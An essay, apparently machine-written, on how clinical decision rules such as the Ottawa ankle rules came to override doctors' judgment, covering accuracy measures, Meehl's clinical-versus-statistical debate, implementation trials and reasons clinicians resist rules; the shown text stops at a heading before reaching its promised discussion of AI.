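# How medical decision rules gained authority over clinicians' judgment, and what that history predicts for AI

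## What a decision rule is and what it means for authority to move

A clinical decision rule is a tool, built from data on past patients, that combines a few findings about a new patient into a recommended action. Doctors use such rules to decide whom to X-ray after an injury, whom to scan for a blood clot and whom to put on blood thinners. Transplant networks use a similar tool, the risk score, to rank the people waiting for a liver. For most of the twentieth century, doctors made these kinds of decisions by judgment. Since the 1980s they have handed parts of many such decisions to rules and scores, sometimes willingly and sometimes because a hospital, an insurer or a law left them little choice.

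A woman comes to an emergency department with a twisted, swollen ankle, and the doctor has to decide whether to X-ray it. Working by judgment, the doctor asks how she fell, looks at the swelling, feels the joint and estimates how likely a fracture is. Clinicians call this overall estimate gestalt. A fracture seems unlikely, but the X-ray is quick, the patient expects one and nobody wants to miss a broken bone, so the doctor orders it. Such X-rays used to be routine. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) notes that before a rule for ankles came into use, clinicians ordered many X-rays that showed no fracture, and that most of these clinicians had thought a fracture highly unlikely.

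Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a decision rule from Canada, the doctor presses on a few specified points of bone and asks the patient to take four steps. If no point is tender and she can take the steps, she needs no X-ray. For many patients the rule makes no difference, because the doctor would have made the same decision without it. Authority moves when a doctor who would have ordered the X-ray does not order it because of the rule.

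That doctor has shown deference, which means following the rule when one's own judgment would have gone the other way. A doctor who orders the X-ray regardless has overridden the rule. Authority is the power to determine what happens in a case, and it has moved to a rule to the extent that the rule's output determines what happens. Counting how often doctors follow a rule therefore overstates its authority, because the count includes cases in which they already agreed with it.

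When a formula and a clinician's judgment disagree about what to do, the decision can follow only one of them. Two psychologists at the University of Minnesota, Grove and Meehl (1996), made this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, in answer to clinicians who saw no conflict because they used both. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

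### Scores, rules and four levels of authority

A risk score combines findings into a number or a probability but does not by itself settle what to do. Adding a threshold turns it into a decision rule. Dutch general practitioners, for example, add up points for a patient with a suspected clot in the leg. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) reports that a patient with four or more points goes straight to ultrasound, while a patient with fewer has a blood test first. Cowley and colleagues report the same distinction between "assistive" tools, which only estimate a risk, and "directive" tools, which come with a course of action.

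A tool's authority depends on the arrangements around it, so the same score can be a suggestion in one hospital and a requirement in another. Most cases fall into one of four levels of authority.

The lowest level of authority is advice, which clinicians may ignore even when they have to use the rule that produces it. A systematic review by Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) of how diagnostic rules affect care included five trials of scores for sore throats. In four of them, the researchers expected doctors to work out the score, but in all five, doctors were free to prescribe antibiotics against its recommendation.

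A default takes effect unless someone objects. In a Dutch clot pathway that Heerink and colleagues describe, a raised blood test result leads to an ultrasound without any step by the general practitioner.

At the third level, the rule is a condition the patient must meet before an action is allowed or paid for. For example, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for most preventive implanted defibrillators only when the patient's measured heart function is below a set limit.

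At the highest level, the rule alone determines the decision. Sanders and colleagues found two Argentine trials of a pneumonia score in which clinicians had to follow the score's treatment recommendation.

### How accurate a score or a rule is

The invented figures below illustrate four measures of accuracy that recur throughout this history. Doctors apply a score to 1,000 people with twisted ankles, 100 of whom turn out to have a fracture. Versions A and B of the score sort people into the same three groups but assign different risks to those groups.

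| Group | Patients | Fracture | No fracture | Risk predicted by version A | Risk predicted by version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 5 | 495 | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 350 | 35 | 315 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 80% |

Suppose the hospital turns the score into a rule and X-rays everyone outside the low group. The rule flags 95 of the 100 people with fractures, so its sensitivity is 95%. It clears 495 of the 900 without fractures, so its specificity is 55%. The hospital avoids 500 X-rays but misses five fractures. If it X-rays only the high group, specificity rises to 90%, but sensitivity drops to 60% and 40 people go home with an undetected fracture.

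A given score always involves this trade-off, and where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Heerink and colleagues observe that clinicians tend to be much more comfortable with rules that rarely miss a disease than with rules that detect it efficiently.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks people, whatever the threshold. The c-statistic measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with a fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen person without one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The table's c-statistic is 0.84 for both versions A and B, because they rank everybody identically.

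The two versions differ in calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Version A gives the middle group a risk of 10%, which matches the 35 of its 350 members who have a fracture. Version B doubles every risk, so it gives the same group 20%. If the hospital's policy is to X-ray anyone with a risk above 15%, version A sends 150 people for an X-ray and version B sends 500. A score that ranks people badly has little use, but poor calibration is easier to repair, as Cowley and colleagues point out, because statisticians can adjust the predicted risks without changing the ranking.

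### Three stages of testing

In the derivation stage, researchers build a rule by recording many candidate findings in patients whose outcomes they know, then using statistics to pick the few that together predict the outcome best. The rule nearly always predicts outcomes better in those patients than it will in others, because the statistical procedure also fits chance patterns in that sample. The problem is worst when the sample is small and the list of candidate findings is long.

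Validation tests the rule on new patients, first in a similar setting and then in different ones. The last stage, the impact study, measures whether using the rule changes care. Researchers assign some hospitals or doctors to use the rule and others to carry on as before, or they compare one place before and after the rule is introduced. They count tests, costs and harm to patients. By Cowley and colleagues' standards, clinicians should generally not use a rule that has only been through derivation. They may trust the predictions of a rule that has held up in varied settings, but should let it direct treatment only if an impact study has had good results.

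The third stage exists because a rule's accuracy doesn't establish whether it helps patients. An accurate rule can still be useless if doctors ignore it or already do what it recommends. Sanders and colleagues add that a rule can also help patients without being more accurate than existing practice, for instance by bringing a decision forward.

Few published tools get that far. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) screened a random sample of 10,660 articles and estimated from it that nearly 250,000 articles presenting new prediction models, including both scores and rules, had appeared by 2024. Of the 109 articles they examined closely, only about a third printed the final model, which others would need in order to test it.

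*External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, by Arshi, Cowley and colleagues from the same group, traced what became of those models. Researchers had validated 18 of the 109 on new patients and had assessed the impact of one. Yet of the 34 models whose developers answered a questionnaire, 17 had entered practice, none of them after an impact study.

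Validation is becoming more common. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* reports a keyword search of abstracts, in which the share mentioning external validation rose from 1.3% in 2007 to 13.9% in 2025. Impact studies remain rare. Sanders and colleagues searched up to September 2016 and found 27 randomised trials of diagnostic rules in all of medicine. The main outcome in most of them was a clinical decision, such as whether to prescribe, rather than the patient's health.

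### Formulas against expert judgment

Researchers asked whether a formula could match an expert long before the ankle rules. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

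A 1941 study closer to medicine tested a 30-item scale that the psychologist Phyllis Wittman had drawn up to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl reproduce the results for 343 patients. Among those who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the items were impressions like those psychiatrists form on the ward, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale's advantage therefore came from combining the data the same way every time, not from using more objective data.

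Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to a later account by William Grove and Meehl, the formula equalled or beat the clinician in every one. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the case to general scientific readers in *Science* in 1989. The fullest count is a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000 and which Grove and Meehl had summarised in 1996. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. A study counted as a win only if the gap in accuracy was at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

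By that standard the formula did better than the clinicians in 64 studies, equally well in 64 and worse in 8. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula, and more. Their training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which clinicians did reliably better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

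Statistical methods have outperformed human judgment far more often than the reverse, but nearly half of the comparisons are ties, and many concern parole, college grades and similar subjects. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between diagnostic rules and doctors' judgment mainly to different thresholds for calling a case positive. A rule that misses fewer fractures than doctors do may simply send more people for X-rays. Whether that is better depends on how harmful a missed fracture is compared with a needless X-ray. The safest reading is that a decent formula will usually do at least as well as a clinician, at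 lower cost and more consistently, which is already a strong reason to use one.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a thighbone a few days ago and is lying in a hip cast. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, but this one clearly overrides the 84%. Each such fact is rare, but there are many different ones, so a busy clinic may meet them fairly often. For example, an ankle rule that relies on tenderness can miss a fracture in a patient whose diabetes has damaged the nerves of the feet, because the patient may feel nothing when a doctor presses on it.

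The reply is that clinicians who are free to make exceptions, as in the broken-leg case, make too many. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had concluded this, and Grove and Meehl later supported it with arithmetic. Suppose a doctor and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. On the other 80 they are both right or both wrong. Exactly one of them is right in each of the 20, so a doctor who was right in 12 would finish four cases ahead. Doctors in the comparative studies hardly ever finish ahead, so their departures from the formula cannot, taken together, do much good.

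Grove and Meehl inferred from this that overrides tend to be wrong, which is a little more than it shows. Doctor and formula tied in nearly half of their studies, and a tie implies that the doctor's departures from the formula were right about as often as they were wrong. They also conceded that departures differ in kind. Some rest on a special fact about the patient. Others, perhaps most, arise because the doctor weighs the same findings differently from one day to the next, and these could hide the benefit of a smaller number of good overrides.

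The hip cast is a persuasive reason to override a rule because anyone can see it and everyone knows it makes going out difficult. When a clinician feels that a patient is different, others usually can't verify the difference or know how it would affect the outcome. Grove and Meehl suggested that, if research supported the idea, clinicians should keep the power to override a rule but require strong grounds for using it. They knew of no study that had tested this.

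The case for formulas was in print by 1954, and later evidence mostly strengthened it. Yet in 1996 Grove and Meehl were still complaining that most professionals predicted by judgment. They mention life insurers as an exception, since an insurer goes by a strong actuarial figure even when the examining physician's recommendation conflicts with it. Physicians on hospital wards had no such rule, and authority over their decisions moved decades later, and only for some decisions. Some of the tools that gained authority had not earned it. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put to use and found that only 27% had ever been externally validated. Accuracy alone explains neither the long delay nor the use of tools that were not externally validated.

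## The Ottawa ankle rules: evidence strong enough to stop an X-ray

Between 1992 and 1995, the Ottawa ankle rules went through derivation, validation and impact studies. Few tools have gone through all three. The emergency physician Ian Stiell led the work in Canadian hospitals, where doctors were X-raying more than four in five injured ankles.

There are two rules, because ankle and foot X-rays are separate sets of pictures. *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department* gives the current wording for the ankle. A patient with pain around the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the joint, needs an ankle X-ray only if at least one of these is true:

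- The bone is tender at the outer malleolus or along the lowest six centimetres of the back edge of the fibula, the outer bone of the lower leg.
- The bone is tender at the inner malleolus or along the lowest six centimetres of the back edge of the tibia, the shin bone.
- The patient could not take four steps immediately after the injury and cannot take them in the emergency department.

*Assessing Compliance With Ottawa Foot and Ankle Rules in the Emergency Department* describes the foot rule, which applies to pain in the middle of the foot. The patient needs a foot X-ray only if she cannot bear weight or has tenderness at the navicular, on the inner side of the foot, or at the base of the fifth metatarsal, on the outer edge.

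### From 32 findings to a handful

In the derivation study, emergency physicians at two university hospitals examined 750 adults with ankle injuries and recorded 32 standard findings for each before any X-ray. The researchers checked how reliably doctors could assess each finding and how strongly it was associated with a fracture. They then used recursive partitioning, a technique that splits patients by one finding after another, to separate those with fractures from those without.

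*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) reports 70 significant fractures on 689 sets of ankle X-rays. All 70 were in patients who were at least 55 years old, had bone tenderness at specified points, or could not bear weight. This first version of the ankle rules had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 40%, and would have cut ankle X-rays by 36%.

The validation study tested that version on 1,032 new patients. It caught all 121 ankle fractures but missed one of 49 midfoot fractures, so the researchers revised both rules. The final version drops the age criterion and one of the foot bones, and adds the walking test to the foot rule. In another 453 patients, it caught all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures.

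*Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) describes the rules as 100% sensitive, but 50 fractures are too few to establish that, and the study's confidence interval for the ankle extends down to 93%. Doctors also differed in how they interpreted the rules. In 116 patients, agreement on the original ankle rule had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Applying the rule still depends on how a doctor presses on the bone and how the patient reacts.

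### Why the rule errs towards the X-ray

Before the rules, doctors who expected no fracture lacked a good enough reason to skip the X-ray. An unnecessary X-ray costs little, takes little time, and hardly anyone blames the doctor for it, while a missed fracture brings the patient back in pain with a complaint. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) suggests that clinicians will do almost anything to avoid missing a fracture, possibly because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation.

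The designers of the Ottawa rules accepted that preference and set the threshold so that the rules would miss almost no fractures, which made their specificity low. Bachmann and colleagues imagine an alternative with 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and suppose it gives the best value for money. Among 1,000 patients, 150 of them with fractures, it would spare about 735 people an X-ray and miss 12 fractures. A rule as accurate as the first Ottawa version would spare about 340 and miss none. A health insurer might prefer the rule that spares 735, but it would save nothing if doctors refused to use it. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose finding out what sensitivity clinicians insist on and designing the rule to meet it.

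Low specificity was tolerable because doctors were X-raying nearly everyone. In the same 1,000 patients, the Ottawa version flags about 660, so a hospital that X-rays 830 or 950 would order far fewer X-rays by following it. A hospital that X-rayed only half its patients would order more if it followed the rule strictly.

This design also limits how much doctors must defer to the rule. When the result is positive, the doctor orders the X-ray that he or she would probably have ordered anyway. Only a negative result is likely to change the decision, and the evidence for the rule is strongest there. The rule also helps the doctor defend that decision if a fracture turns up later, because he or she can point to a recorded examination and a published rule instead of a hunch, though how much that helps in court depends on malpractice law.

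### Two trials in Canadian hospitals

The first controlled trial covered 2,342 adults at a university hospital, which introduced the rules, and a community hospital, which carried on as before. It included patients from the five months before the rules were introduced and the five months after. The university hospital prepared its doctors with a short lecture, a handout, a pocket card and two posters, according to NEJM Clinician.

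*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) reports that ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the university hospital and rose by 2% at the community hospital. Among university hospital patients without a fracture, those who did not have an X-ray left after 80 minutes on average, compared with 116 for those who did. They were about as satisfied with their doctor (95% versus 96%) and no more likely to have an X-ray later. X-ray use did not climb back over the next 12 months.

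Stiell, Wells and colleagues then introduced the rules at eight hospitals in small towns and large cities (*Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, 1995). Stiell gave a one-hour lecture at each, and more than 200 doctors took part. The trial compared 12 months before the rules with 12 months after, and included 12,777 adults. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%. It fell at every hospital, and by similar amounts among emergency specialists, family physicians and doctors in training.

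Per 1,000 patients, the trial's percentages work out as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle X-ray, with or without a foot X-ray | 828 | 609 | −219 |
| Foot X-ray only | 88 | 174 | +86 |
| No X-ray | 84 | 217 | +133 |

For every 1,000 patients, doctors ordered 219 fewer ankle X-rays, but only 133 more patients went home without any X-ray, because more people had just the foot X-rayed. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department and had estimated medical charges of $70 if they had no X-ray, compared with 87 minutes and $162 if they had one. Multiplying those differences by those 133 patients gives savings of about 73 hours and $12,000. Multiplying by 219 would overstate the savings, at about 120 hours and $20,000.

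Even the lower figures are rough. The patients who had X-rays probably had worse injuries on average, and might have stayed longer anyway. But the figures also leave out what hospitals saved when a patient had one set of X-rays instead of two. A saving of $12 per patient is small, but ankle injuries are very common. MDedge cites an estimate that the rules could save the United States $18 million to $90 million a year.

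The researchers telephoned patients ten days after the visit to look for missed fractures. Of 1,301 who had gone home without an X-ray, seven (0.5%) turned out to have a fracture, compared with three (0.4%) of 732 who had been X-rayed. The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases. All ten patients healed without lasting effects, and none had started a lawsuit. At the 0.5% rate, the 133 additional patients sent home without an X-ray would include about one with a missed fracture.

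Stiell and colleagues conclude that the rules did not increase missed fractures, but they had no count of them from the year before. They relied on a comparison within the same year, in which patients with and without X-rays did about equally well. With ten fractures found late in total, this comparison can rule out a large difference in risk but not a small one.

### What the trials left to the doctors

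In these trials the rules were advice. In the eight-hospital trial, the treating doctor alone decided whether to order an X-ray, and was also asked to fill in a form for each patient. Doctors completed the form for 77% of patients and complied with the ankle rule in 95.3% of cases. The fall in ankle X-rays is a better measure of how much authority the rules gained than the compliance rate, and it suggests that they changed the decision for about 22 patients in 100.

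Doctors also overrode the rules in 4.9% of cases by ordering an X-ray that the rules made unnecessary. They seldom did so because the patient insisted. Six of the 1,090 important fractures in the trial were found this way. The doctor had read the rule as negative but ordered an X-ray because of other signs, mainly gross swelling, which can make it impossible to feel the edge of the bone.

If the 4.9% refers to the 5,003 patients with completed forms, doctors overrode the rules about 245 times and found a fracture in roughly one case in 40. Among patients who went home without an X-ray, one in 186 had a fracture. The numbers are small, but doctors seem to have picked out patients at higher risk when they overrode the rules. Swelling that hides the bone is also a reason that another doctor can check, like the hip cast in Meehl's example. Stiell and colleagues say the rules may also be unreliable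 when patients are drunk, have other painful injuries or reduced feeling in their legs, or don't share a language with the doctor.

### Whether the rules caused the fall

Comparing one year with another can make a general trend look like the effect of a rule. X-ray use might have fallen because budgets tightened, different patients came in or doctors everywhere were growing more selective. *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, an editorial in an emergency medicine journal, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs for cardiac arrest. Before-and-after data suggested that the drugs saved lives, but a randomised trial later found that they saved none and caused more bleeding in the skull. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, strongly discourages using uncontrolled before-and-after studies in its reviews of how health services deliver care.

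The eight-hospital trial has this weakness, although a general trend would have had to be large to cut ankle X-rays by more than a quarter in under two years. The 1994 trial is less open to the objection, because X-rays did not fall at the hospital that went without the rules. But it compared only two hospitals, one with the rules and one without, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

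Better evidence came from Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues' *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France* (1997), a randomised trial in the emergency departments of five Paris teaching hospitals. Doctors there had been X-raying 98% of patients. The share fell to 78.9% in the hospitals that introduced the rules and was 99% in the others. The relative reduction of 22% is close to the Canadian results of 26% and 28%, so the rules probably caused most of the fall in Canada.

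Meetings, pocket cards, posters and data forms reminded the French doctors of the rules. The researchers then left only the posters for five months, and the share of patients X-rayed rose to 83.1%. Most of the effect lasted, but some of it had depended on the other reminders.

### How accurate the rules proved elsewhere

Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients. The rules missed a fracture in 47 of them, or 0.3%. If 15% of the patients had a fracture, the rules missed about 2% of those who had one. In most groups, a patient with a negative result had a less than 1.4% chance of a fracture.

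Specificity varied far more, from 10% to 79%. Bachmann and colleagues suspect this is because examiners press differently and some patients show pain more readily than others. A hospital can therefore expect to miss few fractures, but can't easily predict how many X-rays it will avoid.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa Ankle and Midfoot Rules*, Beckenkamp, Lin and colleagues later reviewed 66 studies and estimated the ankle rule's sensitivity at 99.4% and its specificity at 35.3%. Both figures were somewhat lower in the better-designed studies, where sensitivity was about 96%.

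*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) gives the least favourable estimate. It pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. At that sensitivity, the rules would miss nine fractures in every 100, which few emergency doctors would accept. Gomes and colleagues attribute the low figure to three unusual studies, which had sensitivities between 59% and 74%, while all the others reached at least 95%. One took place in a US Army clinic, one used modified criteria that brought in foot fractures, and one was an audit of past X-ray referrals, whose notes may have left out relevant findings. Used as written, the rules seem to miss between one and four fractures in every 100.

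The Ottawa rules also had competitors. Gomes and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 94% for the Bernese ankle rules and 80% for the Leiden rule. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical decision rules to exclude fractures* (2017) found the Ottawa rules among the most accurate for excluding a fracture.

### A yes or a no instead of a probability

The rules give a busy doctor a simple choice between X-ray and no X-ray. Stiell and colleagues credit the rules' success partly to this format, which they thought might be easier to use than a probability of fracture. A doctor told that a patient has a 4% chance of a broken ankle would still have to decide whether 4% is low enough to skip the X-ray. The ankle trials did not test this idea, since none of them gave doctors a probability.

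A Dutch hospital came closer to a test, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial with 79 physicians in the anaesthesia department, some of whom saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen during the operation. Those physicians gave more anti-nausea drugs, but their patients were sick just as often. The researchers then added a recommended treatment to the same prediction. Physicians again gave more of the drugs, and this time fewer patients were sick.

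The second study was a before-and-after comparison, and most of its physicians had taken part in the first study and received its results, so the recommendation may not be the only cause of the change. The result still fits the explanation that Stiell and colleagues gave. A doctor with only a probability has to choose a threshold for each patient, under time pressure and afraid of missing a fracture. Stiell's group had chosen one threshold for everybody in advance, and had decided that avoiding a missed fracture was worth many normal X-rays.

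## What happened when rules were only published and taught

In the Ottawa trials, doctors ordered fewer ankle X-rays after a lecture, a pocket card and a few posters. Trained experts then offered similar teaching to staff from 63 Ontario hospitals outside the trials, giving one-hour sessions on the ankle rules with materials to take away. The staff rated both the sessions and the rules highly.

Cameron and Naylor (1999) found that the share of patients who had an ankle X-ray at ten of these hospitals was 73% before the sessions and 78% after, a difference that could be due to chance. At five control hospitals, which had declined the sessions, the share fell from 75% to 65%. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2024) report in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging decision rules* that X-ray use barely changed at five of the hospitals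 that held the sessions, most of them small, and rose from 73% to 81% at the other five, most of them larger.

The control hospitals had turned the sessions down because they were already putting the rules into effect, so the study compared hospitals that received a lecture with hospitals that had already chosen to change. The ten-point fall in the control hospitals may reflect their local efforts or the enthusiasm that made them start. Nobody assigned the hospitals at random, so the figures can't separate the two explanations.

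The taught hospitals also had less room to improve than those in the earlier trials, which had been X-raying between 83% and 98% of patients, though the control hospitals started at about the same level as the taught ones and still improved. Teaching also failed in Edmonton, where there was plenty of room to improve. Kharel and colleagues describe a trial at four large hospitals there, in which some doctors received teaching, then written guidelines, then feedback on their performance. The X-ray rate at their hospitals rose from 92% to 93%, while at the comparison hospitals it fell from 92% to 90%.

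The content of the teaching probably doesn't explain the difference, since the successful trials had used much the same lecture and handouts. But in those trials, doctors filled in a form for each patient and knew that researchers were counting their X-rays. A likely explanation is that a lecture changes practice when something in the department keeps reminding doctors of the rule. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the lack of any effect from feedback in Edmonton counts somewhat against it.

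### Knowing about a rule and using it

A survey by Graham and colleagues, published in 2001, asked physicians in five countries about the ankle rules. *The Ottawa rules for ankle sprains* (Bachmann and ter Riet, 2004) reports that more than 70% of the Canadian and British respondents said they used the rules frequently, compared with fewer than a third of the Americans, French and Spanish.

Low use had different causes in different countries. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 21% of physicians in Spain had heard of the rules, and 9% used them. In the United States, 96% had heard of them but only 31% used them, so lack of awareness cannot explain most of the low use there. In Britain, where awareness was slightly lower at 91%, 73% used them.

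The same review covers 39 studies of the ankle rules and four other rules. The Ottawa Knee Rule guides knee X-rays, the Canadian CT Head Rule guides head scans, and the Canadian C-Spine Rule and NEXUS guide imaging of the neck. Each figure below is a median from one to six studies.

| Rule | Clinicians aware of it | Clinicians who say they usually use it | Patients whose notes fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
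| Ottawa ankle rules | 71% | 57% | 59% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule | 84% | 56% | 71% |
| NEXUS | no figure | 7% | 77% |
| Canadian CT Head Rule | 42% | 28% | 53% |
| Ottawa Knee Rule | 18% | 18% | 58% |

The figures in the last column need careful interpretation. Only 18% of clinicians said they used the knee rule, but 58% of patients' notes were consistent with it, presumably because many doctors examine a knee that way without thinking of any rule. The 7% for NEXUS comes from a single survey that was mainly about two other rules. Emergency physicians know the rules better than other doctors. In one survey of New Zealand general practitioners, 3% said they used the ankle rules.

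Recent figures are not much better. *Management of Ankle Sprains in Urgent Care* (Alharbi and Al Musaad, 2026) surveyed 74 physicians in Riyadh, most of them family doctors. Nearly all (96%) were familiar with the ankle rules, but only 36.5% said they always applied them. Just 57% identified tenderness at the back edge of the outer malleolus as a reason to X-ray, and 32% identified the same sign on the inner side. Those two shares add up to less than 100%, so the questionnaire may have allowed only one answer. If so, the figures understate what the doctors knew.

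At a London hospital audited in 2024, 37 of 100 requests for ankle X-rays mentioned the rules, against a national standard of 100%. After teaching sessions, 51 of 100 did. *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department* reports that fractures were more common when the request cited the rules, and credits the rules for this. But a doctor who finds a tender bone, which makes a fracture more likely, also has more reason to mention it on the form. The audit included only patients who had an X-ray, so it can't show whether anyone avoided one.

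### Claimed use, correct use and deference

Most surveys measure only whether doctors say they use a rule. A doctor can say this sincerely and still apply the rule wrongly, and even a doctor who applies it correctly may not defer to it over their own judgment.

*Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues, 2004) tested the claim in Canada, where the rules were best established. Of 261 emergency physicians, all but one knew the rules, and 90% said they used them always or most of the time. But when shown ten possible criteria, five real and five plausible but false, only 31% picked exactly the right five. In the full report of the survey, published in 2005, 89% of the physicians called the rules easy to remember.

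Many physicians also used criteria that weren't in the current rules. In *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians’ Radiography Decisions* (Syrowatka, 2012), 55% of the surveyed physicians considered the patient's age and 41% considered whether the patient had broken a bone in the past year. Age was in the first version of the ankle rule, so some may have been remembering a version that Stiell's group had replaced. When the group derived the rules, it found no association between a recent fracture and a new one.

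Syrowatka analysed how 113 Canadian emergency physicians decided 20 written cases. Their decisions matched the ankle rule 89% of the time, but 15 of the 20 cases called for an X-ray, so a doctor who X-rayed everybody would have matched it 75% of the time. In the five cases where the rule made an X-ray unnecessary, the physicians ordered one a quarter of the time. Some followed the rule in all five and some in none. When the rule required an X-ray, the physicians didn't order one about 6% of the time.

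Syrowatka also estimated how much each finding influenced each physician's decisions. On average, the two findings in the rule, bone tenderness and inability to bear weight, accounted for 55% of the influence. Another 18.5% came from the patient's sex, a cracking sound at the time of injury and a previous fracture, none of which helps to predict a fracture. Physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when both of the rule's findings were present than when only one was, although the rule calls for an X-ray if either is present. One physician matched the rule in all 20 cases while giving considerable weight to age, so even perfect agreement doesn't prove that a doctor is applying the rule. The cases were on paper, and the physicians rated their realism at only 6.1 out of 10.

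Written cases can't show whether clinicians defer to the rules, so the change in X-ray rates remains the better measure. In Ontario that rate didn't change, although 69% of the clinicians there had said they were likely to use the rules. Records of rule use can also mislead. In a Pennsylvania study included in Kharel and colleagues' 2024 review, teaching raised the share of patients whose records showed use of the rules after triage from 20% to 83%. The X-ray rate went from 90% to 80%, which could be chance in a study of 60 patients.

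### The reasons doctors give

Some of the most detailed figures on why doctors avoid such tools come from a Swiss survey about scores that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or of dying from heart disease. *Barriers to apply cardiovascular prediction rules in primary care* (Eichler, Zoller and colleagues, 2007) reports usable answers from 356 doctors, of whom 263 rarely or never used the scores. Of these 263, 58% said that a single risk value ignores the complexity of the patient's situation, and 54% feared that the scores would lead to overuse of statins, which lower cholesterol. 51% said they knew their patients well enough to estimate the risk correctly without a score. Reasons to do with time, convenience or not knowing the scores were less common, at 4% to 35%.

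Eichler and colleagues think these doctors mistake knowing a patient well for being able to estimate the patient's risk. They cite evidence that even experienced family doctors may estimate risk less precisely than the scores, which are only moderately accurate. They also point out that 46% of the doctors who avoided the scores based decisions on single risk factors such as high cholesterol, a cruder method, even though they had rejected the scores as too simple. Relying on single risk factors can also lead these doctors to prescribe statins to people at low overall risk, which is the overtreatment they feared.

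Fifty-seven percent said the results often didn't help them decide what to do, and this objection is harder to dismiss. These scores give a probability without recommending a treatment, as did the first version of the Dutch model for nausea after surgery.

Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues surveyed British family doctors for *Understanding clinical prediction models as ‘innovations’* (2016). The doctors ranked lack of time as the biggest obstacle to using clinical prediction models, just ahead of the models' irrelevance to some patients and their poor fit with electronic records. Few chose the option that the models added nothing to their judgment, but when asked directly, 65% said that family doctors could regularly outperform a prediction model. Only 14% of the doctors invited took part, but the contrast suggests that doctors who say they lack time for a model can partly mean that they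 don't think it is worth the time.

In focus groups, Brown and colleagues also found that doctors referring a patient to hospital usually included a score that supported the referral. If the score conflicted with their opinion, they often left it out unless they could explain the discrepancy. These doctors used the score mainly to justify a decision they had already made.

Forgetting is probably a secondary problem. In a Montreal trial included in Kharel and colleagues' 2024 review, medical students and residents scored below 4 out of 13 on knowledge of the ankle rule before teaching and above 10 three weeks later. Five to nine months after the first test, they still scored about 9 or 10. Doctors evidently learn the rule when taught, but the Ontario and Edmonton results suggest knowing it is often not enough.

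Bachmann and ter Riet name two other important reasons from the five-country survey: fear of lawsuits, and patients who expect a thorough investigation that includes an X-ray. Some doctors think a rule protects them from lawsuits, but 17% in one survey thought that using one made a lawsuit more likely. One of the British doctors thought that anyone who has recorded a score must be "very confident and brave to ignore it", and gave this as a reason not to calculate it. Bachmann and ter Riet argue that society as a whole, rather than individual doctors, should decide which tests doctors offer and at what stage, which would leave little room to sue a doctor who followed the rule.

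### Whether rules are better than judgment

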